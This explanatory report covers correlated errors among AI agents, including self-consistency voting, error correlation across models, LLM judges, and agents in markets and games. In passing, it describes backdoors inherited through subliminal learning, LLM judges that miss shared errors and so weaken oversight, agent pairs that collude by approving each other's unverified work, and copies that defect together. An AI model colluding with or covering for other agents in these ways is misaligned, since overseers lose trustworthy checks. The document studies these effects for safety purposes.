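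Differences in context offer limited protection against shared errors, because agents often work in the same environment. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson gives the example of a single code repository used by many agents at an AI developer. Something in the repository that makes one agent misbehave, such as a hidden trigger, could affect all of them at once. Agents may also repeat an error because they saw another agent make it.

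### Random slips and mistaken beliefs

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does help correct random mistakes. Suppose a model solves a sum correctly 30% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over ten other values, so each comes up 7% of the time. If we ask 40 times and take the most common answer, we will almost always get the right one, even though each individual answer is usually wrong. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this method, called self-consistency, raised the score of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems when 40 samples were taken.

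Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time but one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, because it learned a popular misconception. The more often we ask, the more likely the wrong answer is to win the vote. New samples come from the same probabilities, so they only give a more precise estimate of what the model already tends to answer.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) suggested that disagreement among samples could indicate that a model is unsure, but agreement does not show that the model is right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they repeated the same error about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. A method that looks for disagreement among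 samples detected the varying errors well, but did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on the repeated ones. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's frontier models.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Several of the differences could individually be due to chance, but all ten are unlikely to have been in the same direction by chance.

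Reasoning also made the models err less often. The share of problems on which most of their samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the mathematics set, voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. A group of reasoning agents should therefore make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

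Training several models from scratch may not help if they all learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two causes of joint failure. A model that fails because of random choices made during training may succeed if it is trained again, but if the data lack the necessary examples, every training run is likely to fail. Suppose a group of qualified loan applicants makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of including nobody from this group. Every bank that trains a model on that sample may then reject the same qualified people. With a sample of 3,000, the chance falls to 5%.

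### How preference training narrows the answers

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on human preferences makes instances of a model err together. It compares Tulu 3 models before and after a training step that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The error correlation between instances rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

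One possible explanation is that preference training concentrates probability on one favoured answer, so random draws vary less. A higher temperature only partly counteracts this. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 for another model reduced the correlation between errors from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. This possible inflation matters less when comparing the same model before and after preference training.

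### What models inherit from one another

Fine-tuning each agent separately may not make a company's agents much more diverse. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data, so it starts from the base model's weights and may leave most of what the model learned unchanged. It can also introduce new similarities. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a cheaper model with similar abilities. Students of one teacher can resemble each other even if they started from different base models.

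Cloud and colleagues discovered an odd form of inheritance, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when the two had started from different weights.

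They attributed this to how training works. Each step changes the student's weights slightly so that it imitates the teacher's outputs more closely. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, changes that reproduce the teacher's choice of numbers also tend to make it more like the teacher in other ways. In a model with different weights, the changes needed to produce the same numbers may be unrelated to cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the student learns to shift its internal activity in roughly the direction that produced the teacher's bias.

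Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had no system prompt.

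In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) nevertheless produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the table shows the share of students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

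| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base therefore makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The pairs in the last row still had the same design and training texts, but Tang and colleagues also found weak transfer between Pythia and a different family of models. All these models are far smaller than those behind current agents.

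Ordinary text seems to carry biases between model families more easily than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a biased teacher model wrote concise answers to general questions. The bias passed to student models from other families even after the researchers removed every explicit mention of it, and none of the defences they tried reliably detected it in the text. Jürß and Liò could often identify the bias's general topic by comparing the average meaning of the answers with that of unbiased ones. This worked much better when they had an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison. Two agents from different vendors may therefore share a bias that neither vendor can see in its data.

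*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other studies have transferred backdoors from teacher models to student models through subliminal learning. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, so every student model that inherited it could fail on the same input.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied inherited weaknesses more directly. They counted the different attacks needed to fool a given share of a group of models, and divided by the size of the group to get a score. For example, fooling 85% of 20 models means fooling 17. The score is 1/20, or 0.05, if one manipulated input fools all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, if each model needs its own attack.

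In a controlled test, 20 varied programs that recognise handwritten digits were trained further on labels from a single teacher. Afterwards, far fewer attacks were enough to fool 85% of the group. The usual measure, how often attacks succeed against each model separately, did not show this change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude Opus model also had lower estimated scores than the corresponding groups of parent models.

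### How many independent agents a group is worth

The effective number of agents summarises how much information a correlated group provides. Suppose N agents each estimate a quantity, and the error of each estimate has variance σ², a measure of its typical size. If the errors are independent, the average of the N estimates has an error variance of σ²/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

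σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The average of M independent estimates would have variance σ²/M. The two are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

M, the effective number, equals N when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. For any ρ above 0, M cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents are added. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.68 between instances of the same model. At that value, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones, and a million are equivalent to fewer than 1.5.

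Experiments with a simulated betting market support the idea that agents built on one model make the same mistakes. Groups of 5 to 40 instances of one model answered 66% to 70% of questions correctly, compared with 70% for a single instance.

The formula applies to averages, but many groups of agents vote instead. Suppose three agents are each right 90% of the time and the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three err, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. If they are identical and always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

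For a case in between, suppose that all three give the same answer with probability 0.68, as if only one had been asked, and otherwise err independently. The error correlation is then 0.68, and the majority is wrong with probability 0.68 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.028 ≈ 7.7%. The table shows the results for more voters.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents | Very many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 2.8% | 0.9% | close to 0% |
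| **Correlation of 0.68** | 7.7% | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| **Identical** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No number of correlated agents can match three independent ones here. If the five fraud detectors in the bank example shared a draw this often, they would all miss the same fraud in 6.8% of cases, compared with 0.001% if they were independent.

Real instances do not share a draw, but their errors can be correlated even when their samples are independent, because the model is more likely to err on some questions than on others. Suppose it has a mistaken belief on 7% of questions and always gets them wrong, and slips at random on about 3% of the rest. Each agent is again right 90% of the time and the correlation is again about 0.68, but a majority of three is wrong in 7.3% of cases instead of 7.7%, so the correlation alone does not determine how well a vote works. Here the vote corrects most of the slips but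 none of the errors caused by mistaken beliefs.

### Why agreement looks like confirmation

When independent experts agree, we have good reason to believe them. If three independent agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time, they are unanimous in 73% of cases, and only 1 unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. With the shared draws described above, they are unanimous in 91% of cases, and about 1 unanimous answer in 13 is wrong. An operator who chose the group that agreed more often would therefore get the one whose unanimous answers are much less reliable.

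The answers alone don't show whether agreement is mistaken, so a false consensus like the one in the bank example looks like a working system. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that the problem also affects the common practice of using one language model to judge another's work, because a judge with the same blind spot can miss the error.

The institute suggests treating unanimity as a possible warning sign, especially in new or ambiguous situations. Unanimity can't be a general alarm, because even in the correlated group more than nine in ten unanimous answers are right. It is more useful on questions where one would expect competent judges to differ. The institute also recommends other kinds of checks, such as human review or fixed rules, which are less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

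### When the better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Companies may use the same model as everyone else even when shared errors are costly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show why in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two evaluators make errors independently.

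Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the firms can expect the following values, with firm A's listed first.

| | B uses evaluator | B uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses evaluator** | 62.1, 62.1 | 61.4, 63.8 |
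| **A uses algorithm** | 63.8, 61.4 | 61.8, 61.8 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each gains by using the algorithm, which is more accurate than their own evaluators. So both use it and get 61.8 each, although they would have got 62.1 each with their own evaluators.

The firm that chooses second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm hires the second candidate on the shared list, who is worth 50 on average. If both use evaluators, it gets a fresh opinion about the remaining candidates, and its hire is worth 52.7 on average. The algorithm improves the first firm's hire, but that gain is slightly smaller than the second firm's loss.

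Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. This means a firm that chooses second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

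The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the evaluators. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm prefers to keep its own evaluator. If the algorithm were almost perfect, the firm would switch to it. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either, given that its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm using an evaluator does worse against a rival that uses the algorithm than against one that also uses an evaluator. So at this accuracy, both firms do worse when both use the algorithm than when neither does. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to switch, and both still end up worse off.

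The theorem establishes that such an accuracy exists, but not that it is common. In the example, the algorithm does this harm only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing it. The losses can also be small. In one case with three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that each got 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with evaluators. In another, with two firms, the loss was about 4%. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under others it can help the firm that chooses second.

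*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how much harm monoculture does in other models. Both works measure welfare by the quality of the people hired, which doesn't capture what happens to an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates. Someone rejected by one firm still has a real chance at the next when firms evaluate applicants independently, but if every firm uses the same ranking, the others may repeat the first firm's mistake.

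## How far the errors of AI models are correlated

A company can check an agent's work with a second agent that runs on another developer's model. This helps only if models from different developers make different mistakes, and several large studies have found that they often make the same ones.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions). On HELM, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, averaged across pairs of models. Each question there had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where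 most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

These figures are agreement rates, not correlations, and random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of the models that err, and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two models both err independently, they will choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost the HELM figure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about raw agreement. The option may be tempting because the question contains a trap or because all the models learned the same misconception, and the agreement rate alone does not show which.

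On HELM, the answers of two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than those of other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their answers matched about 13 points more often than those of two average models. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

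Kim and colleagues also simulated the hiring problem, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms picked one of 20 language models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But if every firm had judged perfectly, all 20 would have interviewed the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview. The 20% is therefore worrying only to the extent that it reflects shared errors rather than shared good judgement.

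### Models that judge models

Agreement by itself is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A common correction divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option.

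Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. Part of this was deserved, because the judges were fairly capable and models similar to them tended to be capable too. But after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

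The likely reason is that a judge misses errors it would make itself. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that judges on HELM overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes mistook for errors. A company that uses a different model as its judge avoids the most obvious favouritism, but the judge may still miss many of the errors that both models make.

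Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI judges will become less independent just as people find it harder to check the work themselves. However, both studies date from 2025, and many of the models they tested were small.

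### Copies compared with different models

Begin and colleagues tested how much a second model helps by comparing two copies of one model with two different models on the same tasks. They used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran each agent separately. The correlation between copies averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between different models, it averaged 0.40. By the formula for the effective number of agents, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten different models to about 2.2.

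These figures may overstate the correlation in other kinds of work, because Begin and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports much stronger correlations on TruthfulQA and a trivia test than on three tests that rely more on reasoning. It also reports that agents' errors were often more correlated when they debated or passed answers along a chain than when they worked alone.

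*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors in single answers correlated at 0.91 between copies of the same model and 0.59 between different models. Averaging each model's repeated answers to a question raised the correlation between different models to 0.83, because averaging removes random errors and leaves those a model makes consistently. Studies of the same models can therefore report very different correlations depending on whether they compare single answers or averages.

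Newer and larger models also seem to make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. It was only slightly higher for pairs from the same developer, at 0.53 and 0.40.

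Some errors arise from the evidence rather than the models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested agents built on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama that decided how to settle bets on real events. Their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the documents they retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. A fourth model reading the same documents might have made the same mistakes.

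*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested agents on tasks rather than questions, with hypotheses registered in advance. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules determined whether each agent had failed. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. If the two agents had failed independently, each in one mission in ten, the figure would be about 5%.

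Some of that 90% may come from the handoff, since an agent that receives faulty work can fail because of it. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent's model with a different one and kept the handoff the same, the link between the failures became significantly weaker. Choosing the second model from another vendor gave no significant further benefit. A buyer should therefore test whether two models fail on different tasks, rather than assume they do because they come from different vendors.

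Even this kind of test can give misleading results if it measures overlap as the share of missions in which both agents fail, out of those in which at least one fails. If one agent fails on 10% of missions and another on 20%, this share can't exceed half, even if the second agent fails whenever the first does. Their overlap then looks much smaller than that of two equally good copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that such differences in failure rates reversed the apparent ranking of their test conditions. They note this as a caveat to their headline figures and also report an odds ratio, which has no such ceiling.

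### Three forecasters or one?

The errors of models from different developers are also highly correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three work as a single forecaster with some noise, and says that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

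The calculation makes the models look more alike than they are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two models forecast 40% and 70%. If the event happens, their errors are −0.6 and −0.3, and if it doesn't, they are 0.4 and 0.7. The errors move together because both contain the same outcome. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters choose unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is

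0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

Two forecasters who knew nothing and had nothing in common would thus score higher on this measure than GPT-4o and Claude. Better forecasts follow the outcome more closely, which reduces the shared part of the errors, so 0.86 is not the right baseline for these models either. A fairer test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, and would apply the same calculation to the human forecasters.

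Spiro's other finding, which is harder to explain away, is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts cannot remove this bias, because all three err in the same direction. The correlation between their errors does not reflect the bias either, because it measures only how the errors vary around each model's average error.

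### Sameness without a right answer

Agents can also behave too similarly in tasks that have no correct answer. Anthropic asked 30 agents, all running the same model and started at the same time, to build a game together. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate working copy of the code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, which they could have warned each other about.

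Repeated titles are not errors and identical branch names do little harm, but the same tendency could lead many agents to choose the same supplier or rely on the same flawed software. The experiments are an extreme case because the agents had the same model, instructions and starting point. Anthropic expects agents outside the experiments to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude, but still much less than people would in the same situation.

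### Why pairs do not tell the whole story

Correlations compare two agents at a time, so an operator cannot work out from them how often a larger group will fail together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time. In one group, exactly two agents are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none is wrong on the rest. In another, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest. In both groups, any two agents are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as independent agents would be, so every correlation is 0. But all three agents are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the second group and never in the first.

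Chen looked for problems that every model got wrong in a larger pool of 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. No system that chooses among the models' answers can get those 17 problems right, whether it uses a vote or sends each problem to the model most likely to solve it.

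With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 might also be problems with a wrong official answer, in which case every model that solved them correctly would appear to have made the same error. A check of the numerical estimates mentioned earlier flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible errors in the answer key, though removing those questions changed the average error only slightly.

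### Hard questions and independent programmers

Two students who have never met will both fail more often on the hardest exam question, so failing the same question does not show that they copied. Engineers met the same problem decades ago when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently.

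Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually will not. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. This probability is higher for difficult inputs. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

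The first term on the right is the rate at which programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never communicate will fail together more often than that.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions written at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but in a million tests, several failed at once far more often than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such results to ambiguous specifications that different programmers read in the same way, and to shared designs and habits of reasoning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, which found that N-version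 programming could still be useful without independence.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to teams that use different methods and shows that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two versions can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. This supports the Gradient Institute's advice to add human reviewers or fixed rules as checks on AI agents.

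### Adjusting for difficulty

Differences in question difficulty can explain much of the correlation between agents' errors. Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and each gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of questions** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
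| **Each agent wrong** | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| **Both wrong, if independent at each level** | 5 | 125 | 130 |
| **Both wrong, as observed** | 20 | 150 | 170 |

Two agents that each get 30% of 1,000 questions wrong would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 of them if their errors were independent. The agents here were both wrong on 170, which gives a correlation of (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38. Differences in difficulty alone would produce 130 joint errors, so they explain 40 of the 80 beyond the expected 90. If we measure each agent against its separate error rates for easy and hard questions, the correlation falls to 0.24.

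In real data, the difficulty of the cases can explain more than half of the correlation between models' errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of one model predict what a teammate believed in the card game Hanabi. A calculation based only on the difficulty of each case and the model's accuracy predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would be expected if the copies erred independently, and this explained most of the association between their errors.

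In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied a similar adjustment to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Garg is an author of both studies. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers and measured how much agreement remained after accounting for it. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and the models formed two clusters that neither accuracy nor subject matter explained well. The clusters seemed to match the models' developers and families.

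The HELM models may not be independent, because shared errors are hardest to detect when every model makes them. Suppose ten identical copies of a model get 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong. If we judge difficulty only by their answers, those 30 questions look impossibly hard and the other 70 trivially easy, so difficulty seems to explain every joint error. Jo and colleagues saw this when they analysed OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared nearly uncorrelated, and the correlations emerged only as the researchers added models from other developers.

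Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that any verdict on monoculture depends on the baseline and on the models and questions studied. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which causes of agreement not to count as monoculture, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

This objection applies less to the comparison between copies and different models. Begin and colleagues found correlations of 0.68 for copies and 0.40 for different models. Both groups answered the same kind of questions, so difficulty common to all models cannot easily explain the gap, though it may explain much of the 0.40. Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains why more capable models make more similar mistakes, because similarity increased only slightly on harder questions.

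Adjusting for difficulty helps an operator choose a remedy but does not change the estimate of the damage, since both agents in the example fail on the same 170 questions whatever the cause. Replacing one agent with a different model might prevent some of the 40 joint errors that difficulty does not explain. Preventing the rest would require better models, better evidence or a person who finds those questions easier.

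### Traders that share a model

The price in a financial market is informative only if traders know different things or make different mistakes. Begin and colleagues simulated a prediction market, in which traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is correct. Such markets exist for real events, and AI agents increasingly trade in them. Ten agents started with $100 each and traded in turn for three rounds per question. An agent bought shares only if it was more confident in its answer than the current price implied, and it spent more when the gap was larger.

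The market's rules determine how far a shared mistake moves the price. Suppose two answers start at 50% each and three agents are all 95% confident in the wrong one. The first spends $45 of its $100, which raises the price of that answer to 68%. The second spends $27 and raises it to 76%, and the third spends $19 and raises it to 80%. An observer would see three traders betting their own money on the answer, although all three trades came from the same mistaken belief. Markets normally correct such errors by moving money from poor forecasters to good ones, but little money moves between agents that win and lose together.

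Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make the traders differ. Giving each a role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Varying the randomness of their answers reduced it to 0.45 but lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Mixing two model families reduced it to 0.40. A low correlation isn't valuable in itself, though, since agents instructed to bet against the truth had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest ones.

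A lender to investment funds would care most about how often many funds lose money at once. Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of a large loss in a given month. If their losses are independent, the chance that at least five suffer one together is 0.16%. If instead there is a 40% chance that all ten make the same bet, and they otherwise choose independently, the chance rises to 4.1%, about 25 times as high. If the chance of a shared bet is 68%, it rises to 6.9%. The expected number of funds with a large loss is always one, so the lender could not detect the difference from a single fund's record. The correlations measured on quiz questions may not carry over to investment decisions, but even a much weaker link would matter. If the funds made the same bet only 5% of the time, the chance of at least five large losses would still be about 0.65%, four times as high as with independent losses.

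Human investors could produce the same effect if many of them asked the same few models for advice. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those of the language models. They had, but once he accounted for the crowd's movement towards the true outcome, he found no significant influence from the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to follow a model's advice than an inexperienced investor might have.

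## Telling the three failures apart in hard cases

Ten investment funds that lose money in the same month may have made the same mistake, agreed on a bet, or rushed to sell when all would have done better to wait. Their trading records could look alike in all three cases. To find out what happened, an investigator has to change something and see whether the failure goes away.

### Three tests

The payoff test changes the rewards so that the agents no longer gain from the harmful act. The isolation test stops the agents from contacting or observing one another. The replacement test replaces one agent with another that runs on a different model but has the same instructions and tools. The table shows what to expect from each test if only one of the three failures is present.

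| | Conflict | Collusion | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs change** | Ends | Ends | Continue |
| **Agents are isolated** | Continues or gets worse | Usually ends | Continue, unless agents were copying each other |
| **One agent is replaced** | Continues, unless the newcomer gives way | Depends on whether the newcomer joins in | The newcomer may avoid the mistake |

If a failure ends when the payoffs change, it depended on incentives, but it may have been either conflict or collusion. The shared model may still have contributed, since copies may all respond to a reward in the same way. If the failure continues, it may be a mistake or a habit left over from an earlier reward. Cahyono's DeepSeek pairs kept approving each other's unverified work in every episode after the reward for it had ended. Changing the payoffs is therefore a more reliable test with new agents that have no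 memory of the old ones.

If isolating the agents from one another ends the failure, they needed contact, but they may have used it to agree, to punish one another or to copy one another. If the failure continues, they may still be cooperating, because copies of the same model can arrive at the same plan separately. Isolation can also worsen a dispute by removing the agents' means of settling it.

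Replacing an agent with one that runs a different model changes the memory as well as the model, so the replacement test also needs a comparison with a fresh instance of the old model. If the failure continues with the fresh instance but ends with the new model, the model contributed to it. If the failure continues with both, the new model may have the same flaw, since errors are also correlated between different models. In a group of hundreds, replacing one agent may have no visible effect even if the model is the cause.

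### Copies that defect in the same round

In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of one model could talk to each other, and they defected simultaneously. Anthropic treats this as a conformity failure. But the game's payoffs give any agent an incentive to defect, so conformity may explain only why the copies defected at the same time.

A ten-round game between two agents, with the payoffs used earlier, shows how the two causes can combine. Assume that once either agent defects, both defect for the rest of the game. If they cooperate throughout, each earns 30. An agent that defects only in the last round, when its partner can no longer respond, earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. But if its partner also plans to defect in the last round, the agent earns more by defecting in round 9, which gives it 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 instead of 28. If the partner plans to defect in round 9 too, the agent does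 better to defect in round 8.

Agents that think differently would stop this chain of reasoning at different points. Two copies are likely to stop at the same point, each expecting to defect one round before the other. If both start defecting in round 8 because they expect the other to wait until round 9, each expects to earn 28 points and gets 24. Defecting together also does more immediate damage. The pair earns 6 points in a round where both cooperate, 5 where only one defects, and 2 where both defect.

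For the payoff test, we could lower the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate then has no reason to defect. If new agents cooperate to the end, the higher reward caused the original defections. If they still defect, they might have misunderstood the game or distrusted each other.

Running one agent on a different model would test whether the shared model explains why the agents defected in the same round. If they still defected but in different rounds, the payoffs caused the conflict and the shared model synchronised it. Banning messages, while still letting the agents see each other's moves, would show whether they had agreed on the strategy in their messages. Anthropic gives no figures for the game and reports none of these variations, so the explanation remains open.

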